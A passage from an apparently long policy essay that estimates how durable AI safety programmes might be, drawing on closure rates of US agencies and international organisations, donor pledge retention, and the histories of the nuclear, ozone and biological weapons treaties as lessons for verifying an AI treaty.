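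Planning in stages also leaves open how long the money has to last. If the first stage lasted twenty years, a programme with a 5% chance of being lost each year would probably not survive to the second. Bowman's plan partly avoids this problem by leaving much of the later research to AI, so people would not have to sustain a large research effort for long after the second stage began. They would still have to reach that stage and be able to judge the AI's work.

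A safety programme could tie its tasks to stages but also use dates, funding a core team until a fixed date and reviewing the plan every five years if the next stage hadn't arrived. AI100 came to something similar by accident. Its committee brought the first report forward because AI was moving quickly, but kept the five-year interval afterwards.

Setting dates also helps because outsiders can see when someone misses one. Nobody could tell from AI100's founding memo whether a report would be published in 2021 or 2026, but anyone can check the publication dates. By contrast, much of what is known about how the first panel worked comes from its own chair and the committee's chair, who had reason to present it well.

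The company plans are harder to check. AI100's fourth report is due in 2031 and its absence would be obvious, whereas *The Checklist* sets no deadline for its first stage, so a reader could not tell that the work was late until the second stage had begun. The company plans also describe what developers should do when AI is much more powerful, and expensive precautions are easy to endorse before they are due. Whether a company is willing to accept them will become clear only when a precaution delays a product and a rival is close behind. The gaps in the table are weak evidence too, because an organisation can have good arrangements for succession without putting them in a research paper.

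## Statistics on how long organisations and personal pledges last

Political scientists have counted closures of American federal agencies and international organisations over periods long enough to estimate annual loss rates. Most of their estimates fall between Trammell's tentative 0.5% for foundations and the roughly 7% for listed companies.

### American federal agencies

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested the common belief that government agencies hardly ever die. He checked which of the agencies that existed in the executive departments in 1923 were still there in 1973. According to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, he found that 15% had disappeared. That is a loss rate of about 0.3% a year.

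Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this method favours durable agencies. An agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 would never have appeared in either year's list. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure. (Lewis describes the result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, which would be 6%. The two accounts agree if only about 180 of the 421 existed in 1923.)

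Many of Kaufman's agencies had also survived for a long time before he started counting. In the earlier example of sturdy and fragile programmes, the average annual loss rate falls from 2.75% at the start to 1.4% among those that reach their thirtieth year. Someone who sampled only thirty-year-old programmes would therefore find about half the annual risk that a new programme faces.

Lewis instead tracked agencies from when they opened. He used the US government's official manual to list 426 that opened between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had closed by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies were open for a combined 6,550 years, so 251 closures is an annual loss rate of 3.8%, about twelve times Kaufman's.

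Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government abolished it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He left out advisory bodies and research agencies, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A public institute that studies AI safety might have fallen outside his sample, so his rate is not a direct estimate for such an institute.

Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of organisational mortality and was surprised to find the highest average rates in the American federal government, ahead of private companies. But the 7% rate for listed companies is higher than Lewis's figure, so the ranking probably depends on which agencies and companies researchers study.

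### What protected an agency

In Lewis's data, agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those created by executive action. Closing a statutory agency requires legislation, whereas a president can often close the other kind alone. Broad support may also explain part of the gap, since Congress is probably more willing to pass a statute for an agency that already has it.

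An agency's risk of being terminated rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president at its founding. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Lewis calculates that an agency founded when one party controlled both faced more than three times the usual risk once the other party did. War also more than doubled the risk, because presidents reorganised the government to fight the war.

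Neither the size of an agency's budget nor having its own line in the federal budget had a clear effect on whether it was closed, although Lewis had expected large agencies to be harder to close. A safety institute could therefore grow quickly without becoming much less likely to be closed.

Boin and colleagues looked for the same protections among 63 organisations that Franklin Roosevelt's administration set up between 1933 and 1936. Those with a basis in law lasted 37 years on average, counting survivors up to 2007, compared with 23 years for the rest. The eight created by executive or departmental order lasted an average of 8.5 years. Organisations run by a board or commission averaged 34 years, compared with 24 for those without one. These are simple averages, so they don't show how much each feature contributed.

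The New Deal organisations are also a test of Downs's claim that institutions founded at the height of public concern almost always persist. By 2007, 47 of the 63 had gone, and more than half had not lasted beyond twelve years. A change of party cannot explain these early closures, because Democrats controlled both Congress and the presidency throughout those years. Some closures were probably successes, because the organisations had finished their work. The eight relief organisations, for instance, lasted about eight years on average, which would be a failure only if people had still needed relief.

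The 47 deaths occurred over 1,854 agency-years, an average rate of 2.5% a year, but the rate fell over time. It was about 6% a year over the first twelve years and about 1% over the next sixty. After twelve years 46% of the organisations were still open, and after seventy-two years 25% were. A constant rate of 2.5% would have left about 74% and 16%. If a new organisation followed the actual pattern, it would have a 38% chance of lasting thirty years, compared with 46% at the average rate.

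However, the risk of closure can peak after the first years. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argued that politicians close an agency only after learning what it is like, so a new agency has some time before its risk rises. They found that the risk for agencies founded after 1946 did not simply fall with age. Their model also predicts fewer closures when the government is short of money, because closing an agency is expensive. An institute that has survived its first budget cuts may therefore still have its highest risk of closure ahead of it.

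### International organisations

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) covers 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had died.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted a body as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, another body replaced or absorbed it, or it showed no activity for more than ten years. Only four bodies died because their treaties expired, while 48 stopped operating, often without any formal decision. In a later article, she cites the commissions that governed shipping on the Elbe and the Oder, which never met again after Germany withdrew in 1936, though nobody officially dissolved them.

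The average age at death was 23 years, but this excludes the 343 organisations that were still alive, some of them more than a century old, so it is not the lifespan of a typical international organisation. Of the 24 bodies founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015. Over at least 115 years, that is a loss rate of at most 0.7% a year, close to Trammell's estimate for foundations. The sample is small, and many of the long-lived bodies do routine technical work, such as the Universal Postal Union, which helps countries deliver each other's letters.

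Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives the share of existing bodies that died in each decade. It was 29% in the 1940s (about 3.4% a year), 5% in the 1980s (about 0.5% a year) and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. For the ten decades from the 1910s to the 2000s, these shares together imply that a body had a 15.5% chance of surviving the century, an average loss of about 1.8% a year. A treaty body whose founders estimated the risk from a calm decade could be badly unprepared for a war.

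The organisations ceased to exist at a higher rate in their second decade than in their first. Forty-seven did so within ten years of their founding, about 0.9% a year, and around 64 did so in the following ten years, at least 1.3% a year. Like the findings on American agencies, this suggests that a good first decade is weak evidence about the second.

### Members and mandates

Of the organisations with worldwide membership, 28% died, compared with 41% of regional ones. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model gives a much wider gap, but its result is harder to interpret than these simple shares because it includes separate measures of region and restricted membership, which overlap heavily.

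Organisations with more members were also more likely to survive, but the cause could run in either direction, because countries join successful organisations and leave failing ones, and the main analysis used each body's membership at its death or in 2015. The First World War provides a better comparison because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni recorded membership before it began. Of the 47 bodies that existed in 1914, 16 died during the war or in the decade after it. The survivors averaged 14 members in 1914, and those that died averaged 7. Both groups averaged just over twenty years old, so age does not explain the difference in survival.

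Only 2 of the 19 technical organisations died in that period, while both security organisations did. Across the two centuries, technical bodies tended to merge or leave a successor when they ended, whereas security bodies tended not to be replaced. An international body that inspects computer chips would do technical work for a security purpose. Governments would probably judge it by whether they still wanted limits on their rivals' AI, so it would be risky to assume it would last as the postal union has.

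### Bodies that exist on paper

Some organisations hold meetings for decades without making progress. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) classified 70 international economic organisations as alive, dead or zombies for each year between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organisation as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations didn't list it or listed it as inactive, and as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less with each other than their economies and locations would predict. About 52% of the yearly observations were of living organisations, 38% of zombies and 10% of dead ones.

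These shares of time can be roughly converted into annual rates. The average organisation in her data had a lifespan of nineteen years, and all began alive. If every organisation had that lifespan and none ever recovered, a death rate of 1.1% a year would leave them dead for 10% of the time. For them to be either dead or zombies for 48% of the time, about 7.5% of those still alive would have to enter one of those states each year. Both rates are crude, and would be lower if a few long-lived organisations supplied most of the observations. Still, organisations stopped functioning several times as fast as they died.

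Some organisations did recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, stopped holding full meetings in 1994 because of disputes among its members, but it met again nearly two decades later and Gray reclassified it as alive. Trade is also an imperfect test of an organisation's work, since members might trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organisation.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay alive if their staff could make decisions without constant approval from member governments. A headquarters in a desirable city also helped. She had no direct measure of staff quality, so she used as a proxy the extra pay that the US State Department gives employees for working in difficult places, which was zero in Brussels and 50% in Freetown, Sierra Leone.

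The founders of the Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous. Guyana later became one of the poorest countries in the region, and violent crime in the city rose. A review of CARICOM found that young professionals stayed only long enough to improve their CVs, while many senior staff were past retirement age. An AI safety institute in an expensive city could also struggle to keep younger researchers if AI companies offered them much higher salaries.

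### Annual loss rates compared

| Study | What counts as a loss | Arithmetic | Annual loss rate | Lasts 30 years at that rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman: US agencies, 1923–73 | Disappearance | 1 − 0.85^(1/50) | 0.3% | 91% | Misses agencies that opened and closed in between |
| Lewis: US agencies, 1946–97 | Abolition, or a new name, location and functions | 251 ÷ 6,550 | 3.8% | 31% | Some of the work continued elsewhere |
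| Boin and colleagues: New Deal agencies, to 2007 | Abolition, merger or split | 47 ÷ 1,854 | 2.5% | 46% | The early rate was much higher than the later one |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni: international bodies, 1910s–2000s | Any kind of death | 1 − 0.155^(1/100) | 1.8% | 57% | Wars raise the rate sharply |
| The same bodies | Death with no merger or successor | About half of all deaths | 0.9% | 75% | Assumes the same half in every decade |
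| Gray: economic bodies, 1948–2013 | Inactivity | Dead for 10% of 19 years | 1.1% | 71% | Ignores recoveries and differences in lifespan |
| The same bodies | Inactivity or poor results | Not alive for 48% of 19 years | 7.5% | 10% | Also relies on trade as the test of results |

A new public institute is probably closer to the Lewis and New Deal agencies than to Kaufman's, because most of its risk is still ahead. That would give it a 30% to 50% chance of lasting thirty years. A statute or a large membership might improve its chances. Applying the 0.3% rate to a new institute would mean treating it as an agency that had already survived for decades.

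Definitions affect the results as much as the choice of sample does. For example, two European space organisations merged in 1975 to form the European Space Agency. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts both as having died, even though European governments continued to work together on space. In her data, 101 of the 218 dead organisations had merged with another body or had a successor, and leaving these out halves the estimated loss rate.

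Not counting an organisation as terminated when a successor takes over its work can overstate survival, because the successor may not keep the work's purpose. Lewis describes how Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose cotton price forecasts had angered members of Congress, and moved its functions to two other agencies. Economists there had good reason to avoid unwelcome forecasts. Similarly, a government could move its AI testers into a ministry that promotes the AI industry and keep every test, but make the testers less willing to report bad results.

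An organisation can also keep its name but change its purpose. West African governments founded the Economic Community of West African States in 1975 to bring their economies together. It achieved little on trade, but after 1990 it turned to security and developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. Gray's trade measure doesn't count peacekeeping. As with ScotsCare, whether this change was drift or learning depends on what the founders wanted. In a newer policy brief, Gray adds a separate category for organisations that are changing, and compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past. This helps to distinguish organisations that are changing from those that are stagnating, but it doesn't show whether a change is drift or learning.

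### Personal pledges

These studies followed organisations, so their rates don't show how long people keep a promise to give money. People who stop giving rarely announce it, and no official manual records it. More than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can since 2009, but not all of them still give. If 10,000 people had joined at an even pace over seventeen years, about 6,700 would still be giving if 5% of members dropped out each year, and about 4,700 if 10% did.

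Surveys can narrow this range only if researchers know something about the people who don't reply. Suppose 1,000 people take a pledge, and ten years later 500 answer a survey, of whom 450 are still giving. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) The result depends on the other 500:

| Share of silent members still giving | Share of all members still giving | Annual dropout rate |
|---|---|---|
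| 90%, the same as those who replied | 90% | 1.0% |
| Half | 70% | 3.5% |
| None | 45% | 7.7% |

The first row is probably too optimistic, since people who have broken a pledge may be embarrassed to say so or may no longer read the organisation's emails. The last row is probably too pessimistic, because some silent members have changed their address or dislike surveys. Researchers could get a better estimate by trying hard to reach fifty randomly chosen silent members. Even then, those who replied might exaggerate their giving unless they showed receipts.

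Dropout from the effective altruism community is even harder to define. One person might stop attending meetings and reading the forums but continue to give a tenth of her income for the rest of her life, while another might stop giving but keep working for an effective altruist organisation for twenty years. A survey of the community would tend to miss the first person and include the second, so its retention rate could understate or overstate how many people still give.

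A programme can survive a high dropout rate if it keeps recruiting. If 5% leave each year, a group of 10,000 donors needs 500 new ones a year to stay the same size. Newcomers can replace the lost money, but they may care about different causes. A safety programme that depended on them could keep its income for thirty years but have to keep persuading most of its donors that its original purpose was worth funding.

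## Treaties on nuclear weapons, ozone and biological weapons

The ministers who sign a treaty leave office within a few years, and their successors have to decide whether to keep funding and complying with it. Governments have faced that decision for more than fifty years over nuclear and biological weapons, and for almost forty over the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light.

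### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, but committed them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every state has signed, though Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists Israel, India and Pakistan as exceptions. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later.

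Some countries were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons forever, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a first term of 25 years, starting in 1970. A majority of members would then decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. At a conference in 1995, they extended it indefinitely. Many members thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm, so to win their support the conference also agreed on stronger five-yearly reviews, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty could no longer lapse, but members without nuclear weapons had lost their main bargaining power, the threat to let it end.

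The reviews work by consensus, and the last one to produce an agreed final document was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the latest attempt failed on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks among 130 states. The United States insisted that the text name Iran as a country that must never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

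*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that a single regional issue caused the deadlock in each of 2015, 2022 and 2026, and that reviews should not focus on such issues. This explains only part of the failure. The conference's president said the wording on Iran was a very important reason, but more than one section had caused difficulties. Geo News reports that drafters had already removed a call for new American and Russian arms talks. The 2015 dispute was about a conference on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which members had been seeking since the bargain of 1995.

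The treaty has survived even though seven of its eleven reviews since 1975 ended without an agreed assessment of how members were carrying it out. The president called a third such failure in a row "disastrous". If renewing the treaty had required consensus at every review, it might have ended in 1980, though delegates would probably have compromised more with so much at stake.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to acquire them. Governments fund the agency in fixed shares, and from the mid-1980s until 2003 they kept its regular budget almost flat after inflation. For its first decades, its inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that a country had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site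 they regularly visited. In 1992 they found that North Korea had made a false declaration about its plutonium.

In 1997 the agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples there. More than 140 states have brought it into force. The agency could do this without amending the treaty. An amendment would have required the consent of all five nuclear powers and every treaty member on the agency's board. But each state chooses whether to accept the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003, never ratified it and stopped applying it in 2021.

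International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors have had no access to Iran's main nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, although they visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which the agency's yardstick puts at enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that on 19 November four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". A government deciding whether to admit inspectors will notice that inspections did not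 protect Iran's sites from attack.

The NPT sets no limit on how many weapons the nuclear powers may hold. The United States and Russia limited their own arsenals through a series of separate agreements. The last, New START, was signed in 2010 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the two sides extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

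New START weakened in stages before its term expired. Inspections had stopped after nine years in force, and Russia stopped exchanging data after twelve. The limit on nuclear weapons lasted until the end, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both sides claimed to be observing it.

Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Donald Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" and wanted one that included China, whose arsenal had grown since 2020 from about 200 warheads to more than 600. China refused to take part. Wanting to include China could have counted as learning if it had led to better limits, since a treaty between two countries does less to prevent an arms race among three, but for most of 2026 nobody was negotiating any. When the first START treaty lapsed in December 2009, talks on New START were already well advanced, and it took effect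 fourteen months later. In late September 2026, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Washington had wanted China included. But the full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits on weapons and no start date for the dialogue.

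### Ozone

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, members agreed only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Developing countries had until 2010. The treaty has since phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (KT Press, 2026).

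Members could tighten the limits so quickly because of a procedure called adjustment. Expert panels report on the science and the available technology at least every four years. A government that wants a stricter limit on a chemical the treaty already covers sends its proposal to the others six months before a meeting. If the meeting cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The new limit binds every member about six months later, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Members have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because a country that holds out could be outvoted.

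Adding a new chemical is slower, because it takes an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) points out that the protocol had encouraged this. Members did not agree to phase down HFCs until 2016, in the Kigali Amendment. Ten years later, 176 of the 198 members had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%*.

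The first serious danger to the Montreal Protocol was that India and China would not join. Their use of CFCs was still small but growing, and could eventually have undone the cuts made elsewhere. They wanted rich countries to pay the extra cost of switching away from CFCs, and in 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund to cover it. Rich countries pay into the fund every three years, and a committee with equal numbers from rich and developing countries decides how to spend the money. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

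Donors have renewed the fund ever since, but renewal does not guarantee enough money, so counting failed renewals would miss the shortfall for 2027–2029. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for those years, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million, including $360 million in new money and the rest left over from earlier years. That is at most 57% of the estimated need, and 28% less than the record $965 million for the previous three years.

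The protocol has no inspectors and relies on governments to report what they produce and use. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, since 2006. But in 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found from measurements of the atmosphere that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, after 2012. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese factories using the gas because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase, or more, to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

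The cheating therefore lasted for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and stopped soon afterwards. Researchers could not locate the rest of the increase because other parts of the world had too few measuring stations, and this shortage remains. KT Press describes a mismatch between reported emissions of another gas, HFC-23, and estimates from the atmosphere. Campaigners quoted in KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* want members to fill regional gaps in monitoring and act against illegal trade.

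### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Only Russia has made such a complaint, in 2022, when it accused the United States of supporting weapons laboratories in Ukraine. The Council rejected Russia's proposal for an inquiry by three votes to two, with ten abstentions.

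The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the Biological Weapons Convention's official documents, but it greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. A scientist who had worked on the programme defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. By then the treaty had been in force for seventeen years and had not stopped the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

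After Yeltsin's admission, members tried to add a system for checking compliance. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would require governments to declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits from inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. The other members did not continue without the United States. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and delegates had to suspend the conference for a year.

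The American objection had some merit, because the same equipment can produce vaccines and weapons, and a laboratory making weapons could remove the evidence before a visit. But the alternative to inspections under the protocol was also weak. Each government reports on its own activities in a yearly form, which many don't submit.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no permanent staff until 2006, when members created a support unit of three people. They added a fourth post in 2022. A unit of this size can organise meetings and collect forms, but it cannot carry out investigations. The organisation that enforces the separate ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff, including inspectors.

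In December 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, including its compliance and verification measures, and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead work on an AI system for verifying compliance. The working group still hasn't finished in late 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) calls this a "defining test" for the convention. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures would have to cover threats to farming and equipment as well as dangers that AI makes worse. A wider agenda makes scientific sense, but it also gives members more to disagree about, and they must decide by consensus.

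### The three records compared

| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Montreal Protocol | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | No new nuclear powers, and talks on disarmament | Stop making and using listed chemicals | No biological weapons |
| Who pays | IAEA members, in fixed shares | Rich countries, every three years | Members, for meetings and four staff |
| Checks | Inspectors | National reports, and outside measurements of the air | National reports |
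| Updating | Almost impossible to amend, but the IAEA can offer new agreements | Adjustments bind everyone within months | By consensus |
| Most serious trouble | Secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea | India and China staying out | The secret Soviet programme |
| Late 2026 | Third failed review, and inspectors shut out of Iran's main sites | Phase-out nearly complete, funding cut | Talks on compliance unfinished |

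All three treaties are still in force, so counting closures would make them look equally successful. They differ much more in how well governments can tell whether others are cheating, but routine checks missed the worst known violation of each treaty. A war exposed Iraq's nuclear programme, a defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, and scientists who did not work for the Montreal Protocol discovered the CFC-11 emissions. North Korea's false declaration in 1992 is the best counterexample, because inspectors found the problem themselves.

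The outcome after detection depended on who was cheating and what they stood to lose by stopping. China could stop its foam factories from using CFC-11 with little harm to its economy and none to its security. North Korea thought it needed a bomb, and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to build one. Good detection lets other governments respond, but it does not make a determined government comply.

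### Cheap substitutes or good design

A common explanation for the success of the Montreal Protocol is that replacing CFCs turned out to be cheap. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used official American estimates to compare the treaty with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. By these estimates, cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country joined. On those figures, the United States would have gained by acting alone, so a treaty was needed only to bring in other countries.

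Companies had no good substitutes ready for most refrigerators and foams when governments signed in 1987, which weakens this explanation. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. Substitutes were partly a result of the treaty, because companies would invest in them only if they expected governments to keep the limits. This is the same problem that Kydland and Prescott identified with flood plains.

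Institutional design better explains how the treaty became stricter and spread. The regular panels told governments when replacements were ready, and the adjustment procedure let governments quickly turn that information into law. The fund and a ban on trading the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty gave developing countries reasons to join. The CFC-11 episode also shows that substitutes were not always cheap enough to displace banned chemicals on their own, since some factories went back to the banned gas when they thought nobody was watching.

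But treaty design can't have been enough either. The Kyoto Protocol also grew out of a broader convention and set binding targets for rich countries. The United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew, largely because cutting carbon dioxide would have cost them much more than cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. The comparison is imperfect because Kyoto, unlike the Montreal Protocol, set no targets for developing countries and had no trade ban. Comparing chemicals within the Montreal Protocol is more informative, since the same institutions covered them all. Farmers had no equally good replacement for methyl bromide, a pesticide that rich countries were due to stop using in 2005, and the United States obtained exemptions for more than ten years afterwards. The phase-out still went ahead, but much more slowly.

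The most likely account combines the two explanations. Low expected costs made rich governments willing to start, and the treaty's design lowered the costs further and got other countries to join. In that case, copying the adjustment procedure and the fund would help an AI treaty only if its members were already willing to accept limits.

Whether developers and governments would accept limits on the most dangerous AI depends on whether they have a substitute for it. Developers might be able to get most of the economic benefit from systems too narrow to escape human control, just as refrigerator makers could use another gas. A government that thinks the most capable AI would give it a decisive military advantage has no such substitute, so its position is closer to North Korea's than to DuPont's.

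### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Cihon and colleagues use the history of international agreements to ask whether one central body should govern AI. One of their concerns is speed. Countries took three years to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and another eight to bring it into force. AI treaty talks that began now and moved at the same pace would produce binding rules in 2037, a year before Ord's median date for transformative AI. Having more members can also slow talks down. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%, but 125 countries took 91 months to agree a 38% cut in the trade round that began in 1986.

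They expect AI talks to be particularly slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more about the technology than governments do. Both were also true of CFCs, yet the Montreal Protocol came into force less than sixteen months after governments signed it. An AI treaty could move faster if it began with the few countries that make or buy most of the advanced chips.

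A small treaty also has problems. Cihon and colleagues describe a trade-off between breadth (how many countries join) and depth (how much they have to give up). New START was deep but had only two members, and the United States now gives its small membership as a reason for letting it expire. The NPT is broad, but its promise of disarmament is so vague that members have argued about it for fifty years. The Montreal Protocol became both broad and deep by starting with modest cuts, paying poorer countries to join and restricting trade with countries that didn't. Export controls on AI chips could serve as a similar trade restriction, but rich countries would find it harder to pay a rival power to give up AI than to pay for poorer countries' new refrigerators.

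Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution "might break before it bends". A patchwork of separate bodies fails completely only if all of them fail at once. The nuclear record partly supports this, because the NPT survived the end of New START. But within twelve months, inspectors lost access to Iran's main sites, New START expired and the NPT review failed. These agreements were legally separate, but they all depended on relations among the same few governments. Separate AI treaties that all needed American and Chinese support would have the same weakness.

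They also warn that the public failure of a leading institution could discourage later attempts. The biological weapons talks fit this warning well, since members waited 21 years after the talks collapsed in 2001 before setting up another group to work on verification.

The biggest difference between AI and ozone agreements may be how hard compliance is to check. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them, but training an AI system leaves no such trace. AI looks more like nuclear technology in this respect, because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Mauricio Baker's 2023 report *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes that enough preparation could reduce the problems of checking an AI agreement to a level that nuclear arms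 control has managed before. Inspectors would need ways to check what chips had been used for without learning company or state secrets.

The comparison with nuclear technology gets weaker over time. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb has barely changed since 1968, whereas the computing power needed for a dangerous AI system would keep falling. If it halved every two years, as in the earlier example of a halt, it would fall by 16% during the six months that a Montreal adjustment takes to become binding. In the ten years since Kigali, it would have fallen to about 1/32 of its starting level. An AI treaty that relied on ratified amendments would therefore limit the wrong systems for most of the time it was in force. Once developers have trained a dangerous model, controlling it becomes more like controlling biological weapons, because someone can copy the model onto a small drive.

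Binding adjustments would help an AI treaty keep up with the technology, but governments would find them harder to accept than they did in 1987. The Montreal panels could specify a chemical and a phase-out date, whereas a limit on AI would depend on experts' judgement about which systems are dangerous. A government that lost the vote might have to close laboratories it considered essential to its defence. Many governments would insist on a veto over each change, which would bring back the difficulties of the NPT reviews.

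Baker recommends building an incomplete system of checks early, with the legal authority to expand it quickly once governments are willing. The older treaties give some evidence for this. When the Iraqi programme came to light in 1991, an inspectorate with trained staff already existed, and six years later it had an agreement giving it stronger powers. The Biological Weapons Convention had no staff when Yeltsin confirmed the Soviet programme in 1992, and nine years later its members' talks had still produced nothing. The existing inspectorate doesn't fully explain the difference, because Iraq was also a defeated country, which made it easier for other governments to agree. Stix's warning about institutions that are hard to change would also apply to an early AI inspectorate. If it were designed to count chips, and the danger moved to systems that needed few of them, governments might go on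 trusting its reports after they had stopped being a useful guide to the danger.

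## National oversight bodies, asteroid surveys and a foundation's withdrawal

A treaty can outlast one government's loss of interest, but many programmes depend on a single legislature, agency or foundation. In the United States, Congress stopped funding its office for studying technology, and the National Institutes of Health gradually ended a committee's reviews of gene research. The MacArthur Foundation stopped funding work to reduce nuclear risks. NASA's search for dangerous asteroids continues but is far behind schedule.

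### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give lawmakers early warning of the benefits and harms of new technologies. Until then, lawmakers had relied heavily on experts from the executive branch, who were often seeking money for the projects they described. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, supervised the work. In just over two decades, the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. It set out options and left the choice to Congress.

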